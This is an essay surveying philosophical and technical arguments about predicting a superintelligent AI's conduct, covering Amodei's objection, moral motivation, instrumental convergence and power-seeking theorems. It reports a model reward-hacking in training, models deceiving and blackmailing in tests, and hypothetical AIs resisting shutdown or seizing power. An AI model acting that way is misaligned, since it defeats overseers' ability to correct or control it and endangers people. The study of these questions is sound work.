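One way to predict an AI's conduct is to rely on its designers' competence. If they can give an AI a goal of their choosing and make sure it keeps that goal, we can predict that it will pursue the goal, even before anyone has built it. We would need to know who will build the AI, what they will want it to do, and whether they can give it that goal. AI companies publish a good deal about what they want, which is good evidence of their aims but much weaker evidence of the result, because they train a network and then test what they have got.

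Another way to predict an AI's conduct is from motives it inherits. If engineers made an accurate software copy of someone's brain, it might have that person's motives, and might keep some of them after the engineers had made it superintelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or later changes to the software could corrupt those motives. Even if they didn't, we would have to know how that person would behave with more power than anyone has ever had, and people who seemed decent have behaved badly with much less. Language models are harder to predict in this way because they aren't copied from a single person. A model that has learned from both honest and dishonest people could take after either, and we would have to know which traits its later training had brought out.

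We might also predict some of an AI's conduct without knowing its final goal. Most goals take time to achieve, so an AI will usually have a reason to go on existing. Bostrom thinks such predictions work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice the reasons they have. We would still need to know that the AI has goals about the future and acts on them consistently. We would also need to know its circumstances, because software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

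An AI can also have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. It normally has reason to keep its final goals, but Bostrom describes cases in which it might deliberately change them. If nobody would make a deal with it for fear of being cheated, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Someone who knew only that agents tend to protect their goals would have predicted this AI's behavior incorrectly.

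The three approaches can also give conflicting answers. Designers may want an AI that lets people switch it off, while reasoning from instrumental goals suggests it will resist. To decide which prediction to believe, we would need to know how well the designers had succeeded.

### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known recent case against predicting an AI's conduct from first principles. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thinks would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and asks how likely it is to make that choice.

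He sets out the pessimists' argument roughly as follows. Developers train an AI on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns to seek power, either for its own sake or as a step in whatever it is doing. When it starts working in the real world, it seeks power there too, at our expense.

Amodei objects that people have mistaken this vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks those who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a neat story about such systems turns out to be wrong. The argument depends on how a model will generalise from millions of training environments, which he says has repeatedly surprised developers.

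In one of his examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The developers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, and that this would help them understand the environments. Few people reasoning only about incentives would have predicted that permission to cheat would make a model behave better.

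The explanation makes sense in hindsight, and it fits the models that turned malicious after learning to write insecure code. So Amodei's example doesn't show that theories about AI are useless. A theory about the characters that models take on could help developers anticipate such results, but researchers would have to base it on observations of models and test it on new ones.

His other main objection is that the pessimists assume an AI will pursue a single, narrow goal and choose its actions purely by how well they serve it. He says real models are psychologically much more complicated, and his account of how they acquire their characters is close to that of Marks and colleagues. He adds that training can teach a model how to go about a task. An AI trained to write software might understand that it could write more if it controlled all the world's computers, and still just write the software,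 because that is how it learned to work.

Amodei denies that first principles make disaster inevitable or even probable, but he does not think that AI is safe. Models already do many strange things for many reasons, and he expects some of that behaviour to be persistent and destructive. An AI might read stories about machines that rebel and conclude that machines are supposed to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for killing animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate everyone else. He adds in a footnote that the pessimists make other hidden assumptions, and that noticing them should make us worry less about their particular story but more about behaviour nobody has foreseen.

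### Whether Amodei attacks a straw man

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a position that the pessimists don't hold. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that people describe a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain, and that one that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly rule it out, especially to an agent that isn't sure what it will eventually want.

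A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* rejected the accusation that Amodei had described the pessimists' view unfairly. The reader argued that if an AI wants a hundred things and gets enough of some sooner than others, it will end up spending nearly everything on whichever one it is slowest to get enough of, and so behave much like an AI with one goal. The reader thought Amodei was wrong to call this a hidden assumption, because the pessimists had argued for it carefully, and recommended Byrnes's essay on ruthless AI as a better reply.

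An example shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI spends *s* units of resources on staples and *p* units on paperclips, and values the result at (1 − 1/*s*) + (1 − 1/√*p*). Neither part can be worth more than 1, but the staples get close to that limit sooner. With 8 units to spend, the AI does best by spending 4 on each. With 10<sup>20</sup> units, it does best by spending only about one part in 70,000 on staples, so it would seem to an observer to care only about paperclips.

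But one part in 70,000 is a great deal, since Earth receives less than one part in a billion of the Sun's output. If the AI's lesser goal had been human welfare instead of staples, and it had valued our welfare in the same way, that share would have covered our sunlight many thousands of times over. So Yudkowsky is right that adding staples doesn't help us, but the number of goals matters if Christiano is right that a mind with more of them is more likely to have a kind one. Yudkowsky's reply works only if none of the hundred goals is about people, and he and Christiano disagree about whether any would be.

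Yudkowsky's reply also does not address Amodei's point about method. An AI could have any number of goals and still not choose every action by calculating its consequences. Mowshowitz answers that models are complicated only because they have limitations to work around. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to overcome those limitations and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. He may be right about how it would pursue its goals, but an AI could become more efficient without caring about fewer things.

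Amodei's criticism is partly fair. He is right that the usual argument needs an AI that plans consistently and on a large scale, and people who make the argument still have to show that training will produce one. But Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't need an AI with one simple goal, since the squirrels in their example have a jumble of urges and no single aim. Amodei also doesn't name the people he is answering, which makes it hard to tell whether he has described them correctly.

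### Engineers and philosophers

Amodei and his critics also disagree about which evidence to trust, a question AI researchers had argued about before ChatGPT existed. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) and other posts in its series, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts two approaches to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start by imagining very advanced systems and are willing to learn from thought experiments such as the paperclip maker.

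Engineers and philosophers can agree about a problem for different reasons. Both might worry about AIs with the wrong objectives, the engineers because of what Facebook's recommendation system has done and the philosophers because of arguments like Bostrom's. They may also disagree about which failures matter. If a self-driving car can't cope with unusual roads, a philosopher may expect more data to fix it, and worry more about tasks for which people could never supply the right data.

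Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and came to think that most of his colleagues underrated philosophy. Machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new abilities simply because developers made them larger. He argued that anyone who took this evidence seriously should expect future systems to differ in kind from present ones, and should use thought experiments to consider how. He also thought that philosophers underrated experiments, because well-chosen results from current systems often apply to later ones.

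A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another post in the series, asked Steinhardt whether he had any evidence that philosophers made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that he didn't think either approach was better overall. He said that most people in machine learning would rely about 95% on experience and 5% on philosophy, and he recommended something closer to half and half.

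How much to rely on experiments and how much on philosophical argument depends on the question, and the balance can't be exact. Experiments are the better guide to next year's model if developers build it in much the same way as this year's. To predict the conduct of a system unlike any that exists, an engineer also has to assume which differences matter, and may not notice making that assumption. A philosopher who has noticed that present experience might not apply still needs a reason to prefer one account of the future to another.

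### Why neither side has a conclusive argument

Nielsen contrasts the debate about superintelligence with the one about relativity. Physicists found it hard to believe that moving clocks run slow, but they soon had to accept it because of the evidence. People who argue about the danger from superintelligence often change their minds about details but rarely about whether the danger is serious. Nielsen thinks the danger is real, but he doesn't find the arguments on either side very good. At first he was inclined to blame the people making them, but he later decided that the subject was extremely difficult.

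He gives three reasons. The most persuasive argument that an AI could kill everyone would be a detailed explanation of how, and publishing one might help somebody do it. A persuasive argument might also prevent what it predicts. If someone in about 1940 had shown convincingly that a nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. Finally, any plan we can describe in detail is by definition one that humans can think of, so we can't describe the plans that only a superintelligence would find.

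These reasons make it hard to settle whether AI will cause human extinction, which isn't quite the same question as whether an AI would care about us. But his point about self-defeating predictions applies to character too. If researchers proved that a way of training AIs made them callous, developers would have a strong reason to stop using it, and the callous AIs might never be built.

People who think we are safe face the same difficulties. Someone who says that a superintelligence could not find a way to defeat us has to rule out plans that no human could think of, as well as the ones people have described. Nielsen says we can still be sure of some limits, such as that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics. But it could harm people in many ways without breaking them.

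### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

We may be able to foresee something about what a superintelligence will do even if we can't foresee its plans. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted all its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But as *Vingean uncertainty* points out, they knew that it would try to win. They could predict the outcome of its moves better than the moves themselves.

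In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines guessing the next move of Kasparov or a lesser grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player gives him reason to expect Kasparov to win, but doesn't help him predict any particular move.

A reader of *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins, which aren't intelligent, are like this too. Nobody can predict a single toss, but we can be confident that many tosses will come out close to half heads. That is true, but the two predictions work for different reasons. Chance variations in the tosses tend to balance out, even though the coin does nothing to correct a run of tails. We can predict that Kasparov will win because he chooses each move with winning in mind and will change his plan if his opponent surprises him.

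Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* similarly contrasts Deep Blue with a program that moves at random. If the random program makes a move that looks terrible, it probably is terrible and we can expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes one, we should suspect that it has found something we missed.

All this depends on knowing what the player wants. In one version of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. If we didn't know which version a brilliant player thought she was playing, we could infer from her skill only that she would probably get the result she wanted. We couldn't even be sure that she would protect her queen, since in the losing version she would try to give it away. An adult who lets a child win at chess also gets the result he wants, though anyone who looked only at the score would think he had played badly.

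The chess example supports part of the pessimists' case. If a superintelligence wanted something incompatible with our survival, we would have good reason to expect it to win, even if we couldn't say how. But the example is not evidence about whether it would want such a thing. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it down, and the developers of language models are not in that position. Arbital suggests that we may sometimes know more about an agent's instrumental strategies than about its goals, but the queen example shows that even a natural guess about strategy can be wrong if we have misunderstood the game.

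### Arguments for reassurance

Anyone who distrusts neat arguments that AIs will seize power should also distrust neat arguments that they won't. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind because it will understand morality is also making a prediction from first principles, and so is someone who expects an AI to be harmless because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Amodei considers the second argument, whose supporters say that an AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner or a model aeroplane, has nowhere to get an impulse to murder people. He responds by pointing to models' behaviour in tests, which has already included deception and blackmail.

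Declining to predict what AI will do can still depend on a prediction about how AI will develop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares us to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. It therefore looks only a limited way ahead and leaves what comes later to people who will be better placed to judge. This is sensible if there will be time to judge. The essay assumes there will be, because it rejects the idea that AI might suddenly become far more capable.

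Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that AI companies have reversed the burden of proof by demanding proof that their work will destroy the world, when they should have to show that it won't. He is right that a gap in the pessimists' argument doesn't show that an AI is safe. But it doesn't follow that the two outcomes are equally likely, or that nobody may build anything until someone has proved it safe. How to act when neither side can prove its case is a separate policy question.

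Amodei mostly holds his own hopes to the same standard. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written account of its values and character, and he is fairly optimistic that this training will hold up in new situations. But he says no one can be sure, because a model might behave well in every test and badly in circumstances nobody had tested. He therefore also wants researchers to examine the calculations inside the model, as a watchmaker might open a watch that still keeps time to check whether a part is about to break.

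## Whether knowing what is right would move an AI to do it

People who expect intelligence to make an AI moral may be right that there are moral facts and that a superintelligence would discover them, but the discovery would protect us only if it changed what the machine did. They therefore need something like the claim that nobody can know what is right without wanting to do it. If that were true, we could predict, before anyone had built a superintelligence, that it would want to do whatever it knew to be right.

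People often seem to act on what they understand. In a summary of his paper on superintelligence, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century became supporters of Nazi Germany. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, and that turned them against it. But the Nazis dismissed many of these scientists for being Jewish, which gave them other reasons to oppose the regime. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported Hitler enthusiastically. The scientists who opposed him on principle presumably already cared about other people, and a superintelligence might not.

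### Internalism and externalism

The strong form of motivational internalism holds that when any mind, however unusual, sincerely judges that it morally ought to do something, that judgement brings some motivation to do it. The conditional form limits this claim to agents who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational.

Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. They think a moral judgement leads to action only when the person also has a suitable desire, such as the desire to be good. Most people may have such a desire, and it may be deep in human nature, but a mind could lack it and still make moral judgements.

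The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the dispute with a woman, Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes protests outside a clinic. Her friend Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good person who isn't depressed or weak-willed. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks internalism explains this best, because on that view the motivation comes with the judgement and changes when the judgement does. Externalists can say that Jones has wanted to do the right thing all along and has changed her mind about what it is.

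Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong motive. He thinks that someone who helps a friend should care about the friend, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, is "a fetish or moral vice". The philosopher Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that a good person can care about both. A desire to be moral may prompt her to help someone, and she may then come to care about helping him for its own sake.

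Externalists also point out that moral judgements affect people very differently. Two people may agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to give. An internalist might answer that the second person has some motivation, but that a stronger wish to keep the money hides it.

Both theories can explain Jones, because most people want to be good, but they differ about an AI that may lack that desire. If Smith is right, an AI that sincerely came to judge killing wrong would acquire some motivation not to kill. If the externalists are right, it would also need a desire to do what is right, which its developers might have failed to give it.

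### Häggström's argument

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) considers how internalism might help to show that a superintelligence would have to be moral. The argument has three premises, which Häggström later called the Moral Realism Tall Order: there are moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and internalism is true. If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what was right and be motivated to do it.

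Häggström presented this as one of four challenges to Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want. He judged them "far from conclusive" but thought they justified some caution about the account's predictions.

The argument needs internalism because knowing a fact doesn't usually determine what an agent cares about. Häggström points out that the Go program could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, yet care about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. Even if the Ten Commandments turned out to be the true morality, realists would have to explain why learning this would change what the program cares about. Häggström remarks on how benign the universe would be if moral knowledge had this effect, since its laws would both allow matter to form intelligent minds and guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent mind tried to do good.

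Häggström's version also needs an unusually strong internalism, on which knowing what is right compels an agent to do it. According to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, Plato held something like this view, and thought people could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good would overcome any contrary inclination. A superintelligence like that would be safe to live with, at least if harming us would be wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation normally overrides all others. Internalists today usually claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. An AI could therefore be reluctant to kill us and do it anyway. If sparing us took very little, though, even a slight reluctance might be enough to stop it, as Christiano argued about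 slight kindness.

### Dung's reply

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and asks what it would rule out. His test case is the amoralist, who can say correctly what morality requires but has no motivation to do it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her students sound advice, but has no inclination to follow it herself. Real amoralists may also exist. According to Bromwich (2013), externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as examples.

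Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises, even when she says so. Some think she uses "ought" to report what other people consider obligatory. Others think she doesn't fully understand the word.

Dung then imagines a superintelligence in the professor's position. It says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist has to say that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That may be right about its state of mind, but it doesn't change the fact that the AI killed everyone.

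Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't imply that an intelligent mind will make such judgements. Similarly, knowing that bachelors are unmarried by definition doesn't help us predict whether a particular man will marry. Dung adds that the professor's statements fall short of sincere moral judgement because they don't motivate her, not because she lacks intelligence. Making her more intelligent might improve her papers without changing what motivates her.

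The same difficulty arises for other definitions of a moral machine. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI would have its own ethics if it could derive moral principles, intended to act on them, and could revise them when they proved inconsistent. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, which won at chess through massive calculation using rules people had supplied, with AlphaGo, which found new strategies that professional Go players later studied. An AI that merely repeated the moral rules it had learned would be like Deep Blue. Dung's paperclip maker would also fail Lu's test, because it doesn't intend to act on what it says, but it would still be just as dangerous.

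Lu's account defines an intention by how it guides an agent's plans and actions, so a machine could intend to do right without feeling anything. Lack of feeling is therefore a bad reason for thinking that morality could never motivate a machine.

Dung's reply shows that Häggström's three premises don't guarantee a moral superintelligence, at least if internalism means what its defenders usually mean by it. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to be immoral, and Dung himself says that most of his argument is negative.

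### Whether indifference is a failure to understand

The best internalist answer to Dung is that the amoralist doesn't understand morality as well as she seems to. The philosophers John McDowell and Margaret Little think a virtuous person has a fuller conception of a situation than other people do, and that anyone who shared it would be motivated to act well. Suppose two people at a party notice a guest standing by himself, but only one of them sees that he is miserable and needs someone to talk to, and goes over to him. On this view, the person who doesn't go over has missed something about the situation.

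If indifference to what is right is a failure to understand it, more intelligence might correct that failure. A superintelligence is better than people at nearly every cognitive task, so we would need a reason to expect it to be worse at understanding what is right. Dung says the amoralist's failure does not depend on her intelligence, but McDowell and Little give a reason to doubt that.

Their view also suggests a way to detect an amoralist. A colour-blind man can learn that tomatoes and fire engines are red, but he will make mistakes about the colour of objects nobody has described to him. Likewise, the professor may do well with familiar moral problems because she has read what others say about them, but do badly with new ones. If so, an AI that reliably solved new moral problems would have to understand what the professor doesn't, and would therefore care about doing what is right.

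But with an instrument that measures the wavelength of light, the colour-blind man could sort new objects by colour better than anyone with normal sight. A superintelligence might similarly predict what a kind and thoughtful person would conclude about a new case, and could then give excellent answers to moral questions without caring about any of them.

McDowell and Little could insist that such a machine would lack real moral understanding. That would preserve their theory but wouldn't make the machine less capable. Bostrom allowed for such a machine in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*. To answer him, an internalist would have to show that an AI without this understanding would also be worse at something practical, such as planning or science. Railton's evidence about children and psychopaths comes closest to showing this, but it is more about understanding people than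 caring about them.

Depression is another problem for the view. A woman who becomes depressed may still believe that she ought to visit her sick father, yet feel no motivation to go. It is hard to say what she has stopped understanding. If she can lose her motivation while her understanding stays the same, then understanding what is right is not always enough to motivate someone to do it.

Conditional internalists can explain her case by saying that she isn't psychologically normal at the moment. It is much less clear how to apply that condition to an AI. If a normal AI is one that resembles other AIs, a whole generation could count as normal while being indifferent to morality.

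The other common condition, practical rationality, has a similar problem. If it is only skill at choosing effective ways to reach one's goals, the professor could be perfectly rational, and conditional internalism would be false. If it also includes acting on one's moral judgements, conditional internalism is true, but we don't know whether a superintelligence would be rational in that sense. Chalmers noticed the same gap in the argument from Kant.

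Dung is right that internalism can't guarantee good conduct, but he hasn't shown that moral understanding and motivation are unconnected. They usually go together in people, and nobody knows whether moral understanding itself motivates people or whether their other desires do.

### What philosophers believe

These premises have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Among the same specialists, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows a similarly even split among all 1,429 respondents to the question, with 41.01% for internalism, 39.33% for externalism and nearly 12% undecided.

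Opinion shifted slightly toward externalism between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. When people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well are included, support for internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63% and support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

We can't work out from these figures how many philosophers accept both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, we could multiply the metaethicists' shares and get about 27%. But if the same people answered both questions, the totals would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 41%. Dung says that being a realist seems to make someone more likely to be an externalist, in which case the true figure is below 27%. He gives no data for this, but there is good reason to expect it. Some anti-realists think that a moral judgement expresses something like a desire, so they can easily explain why it motivates. Realists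 usually think it is a belief about a fact, and beliefs about facts don't generally motivate by themselves. For example, believing that an antibiotic will cure your infection motivates you to take it only if you want to get better.

### An illustrative calculation

Even if we knew exactly how many philosophers held each view, we would still have to decide how likely each view was to be true. The following figures are invented and only show how the premises combine.

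| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Probability that all the claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral facts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A superintelligence would know them | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Knowing them would move it to act on them | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| They favour human survival | 0.7 | 0.13 |

The full calculation is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.1344, or about 13%.

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a claim given that the earlier ones are true. The 0.4 is the chance that an AI that knew the moral facts would act on them. It is not the share of philosophers who favour internalism, although the two numbers happen to be close. An internalist who accepted Dung's reply might put the chance much lower, and an externalist might put it at 0.9 if she expected developers to succeed in giving the AI a desire to do what is right.

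The result also depends on using "know" in the same sense throughout. Suppose an externalist thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI will know that killing is wrong, and a 40% chance that this knowledge, if the AI has it, will stop it from killing. A strong internalist might expect exactly the same behaviour but refuse to call it knowledge unless the AI has the motivation. Leaving aside cases in which the motivation is too weak, she would put the chance of knowledge at 32% and treat the motivation as certain, so both would reach 32%. It would be a mistake to combine the externalist's 80% for knowledge with the internalist's 100% for motivation, because that would raise the final answer from 13% to 34% without giving any new reason to expect the AI to behave well. Dung objects, in effect, that the argument from internalism makes this mistake.

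The answer can vary greatly with the estimates. It would be 19% with the moral realist blogger's 85% for realism and the other figures unchanged, 66% if all four probabilities were 90%, and about 3% if the chance that knowledge would move the AI were only 10%.

These results concern only one way in which we might be safe, so they don't give the probability that we would survive. We might also survive because training had made the AI kind, or because it couldn't defeat us. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but in 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. He also notes that it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to claims about the nature of morality, which may not be ordinary factual claims, though he thinks we can set the problem aside when we need only a rough conclusion.

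### Whether true morality would favour humans

The last claim gets a probability of only 0.7 because a superintelligence might not share the view, held by almost everyone, that it would be wrong to kill all humans. The essay on Oxford University Press's blog explains why. Understanding the world usually helps an agent get whatever it wants, so superintelligences would probably try to understand the universe more deeply than we do. They might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might change what every rational agent wants. The essay calls the common assumption that such values would be friendly to us "illicitly anthropocentric". We might expect humans to settle on a God who cares about humans, but we have no right to expect that of other minds, and the God they discovered might find us irrelevant.

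The argument doesn't depend on God. If moral truths are to persuade every rational mind, they presumably can't rest on concerns that only humans have. Such truths might still protect us. A machine that accepted Kant's moral law would have to respect us, because we are rational too. But a machine that accepted a morality based only on pleasure might have no reason to preserve us, as in Bostrom's example of the pleasure-maximising superintelligence.

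A realist could reply that our moral judgements are the best evidence we have about moral facts. Many people believe in moral facts because they are certain that some acts, such as torturing a child for fun, really are wrong. Exterminating humanity seems about as clearly wrong. If we can rely on our judgements to conclude that there are moral facts, we should also be able to rely on them to conclude that exterminating humanity is wrong.

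This is a strong reply, and someone who became a realist for this reason could reasonably choose a figure well above 0.7. But our judgements are more reliable about familiar kinds of killing, with victims and motives we can recognise, than about whether a superintelligence should let humanity die out gradually to make room for beings with far better lives. People have also been confidently wrong about whose interests count, usually in their own favour. All the judges in this case are human, so they may be biased in the same way.

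The essay also warns that trying to make an AI friendly might backfire. It says a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can frustrate and relationships that can go badly. It would therefore have to be a rational agent. If Kant was right, all rational agents eventually come to share the same values, and this one might realise, as a less reflective machine never would, that we don't matter and give up on us, however reluctantly.

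That danger is real only if the shared values are bad for us, and an AI that never reflected might pursue an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. But the warning bears on whether developers should train an AI to want to do whatever is right, as the externalists' Jones does, or to care about people directly, as Smith thinks a good person would. If acting against humans turned out to be right, the first AI would do it, while the second might still protect us. Dung thinks that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Anyone who would resist it anyway has a reason to prefer the AI that cares about people.

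## What can be inferred about an agent whose goals are unknown

An AI might know what is right and not be moved to do it. Its conduct would then depend on its other goals, and nobody knows what goals a future superintelligence will have. Some people think we can predict its conduct anyway, because an agent with almost any goal would find it useful to survive and gain power. If they are right, an AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal.

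### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) warned in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He used the word "drives" for tendencies, such as self-improvement, that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". Suppose a robot wants only to play good chess. Money would buy it books, lessons and faster computers, so it has a reason to get money. Even without being programmed to steal, a robot that cares only about chess would have no objection to robbing people at a cash machine if it could get away with it.

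Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge that willpower might resist, and an agent can pursue something useful without feeling an urge to, as people do when they file tax returns.

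The argument about resources applies even to AIs with limited goals. An AI that cared only about what happened on Earth might still want material from other star systems, to build defences for Earth and computers to plan its future. Once it could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, a single launch might eventually bring in material from much of the observable universe. Even an AI whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but an AI that had nothing better to do and lost nothing by checking would have no reason to stop.

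Bostrom also describes exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable advisers may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Powerful rivals may already have taken everything within an agent's reach. Bostrom says competition between superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

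The thesis is meant to predict an AI's conduct without knowing its goals. Whatever the AI wants to achieve in the future, people could stop it by switching it off, and they occupy land and use energy that it could put to other purposes. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might therefore cooperate with us for as long as we were useful, and turn on us as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without us. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

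### A small example of the theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of this claim. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). A small example shows the idea. An AI can let people shut it down, which leads to one end state, or it can stay on and then choose among three others. It cares only about which end state it reaches. We don't know how much it values each one, so we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes a tie practically impossible. Each state then has a 1/4 chance of being the most valuable to the AI, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

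We don't need to know the shape of the distribution. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of these arrangements, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues make the same kind of comparison in more complicated environments, as the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. If one choice leads to everything a second choice does once the states are relabelled, at least as many arrangements of values favour the first choice as favour the second.

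They define the power of a position as the value of the best future an agent could reach from it, averaged over all the goals the agent might have. In the small example, if each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5 and staying on has a power of 0.75.

The three-in-four result depends on training favouring no end state. Suppose there is an 80% chance that training makes the AI value shutdown most, and a 20% chance that it leaves the AI's values random. The probability that staying on is best is then 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%. Shutdown would be the more likely choice even if the chance of successful training were only slightly above one in three.

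Training could also have the opposite effect. Developers usually reward an AI for finishing its task, and it may have to stay on to finish. If there is an 80% chance that the AI's most valued state is the one in which the task is finished, and its values are otherwise random, the probability that it prefers to stay on rises to 95%. The three cases differ only in what they assume about training.

### Power as a range of options

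The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from a more general definition of power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, he imagines that they are randomly generated. Every outcome is equally likely to be one the agent values highly, and any pattern of values is possible except indifference between all outcomes. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

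Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. Someone who has to toss a coin to decide between tea and coffee can produce only one set of probabilities, while someone who may choose either drink or toss the coin can produce that set and many others. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent produce every set of probabilities that the other does, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it.

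Survival roughly fits this definition. An agent that survives can still influence events, and it loses no options, because it could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it no longer existed. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

This is a better argument than counting end states, because it doesn't depend on which goals are likely. Whatever an agent wants, adding to its options can't make its best option worse. But the argument assumes that the agent values staying on and doing nothing as much as being off. An AI that wants to obey an order to shut down doesn't, because staying on would be disobeying, even if it did nothing.

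Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an AI can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An AI that would be satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes would prefer the first position, where it is certain to get one of the nine, because its chance in the second is only 11/12. An AI that wants only one of the ten would prefer the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't predict which position an AI would prefer without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it, which depends on its goals.

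An AI's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That much power would make almost any goal easier to achieve, so the AI would want it unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and those who seek power take large risks and sacrifice a quiet life. If AIs live in a world like that, he thinks, instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about what they will do. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but that it may be of limited use for prediction. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

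### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems fall short of what the case for catastrophe requires. In that case, which he takes from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, people will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, and this will eventually leave all of humanity without power, which would be a catastrophe.

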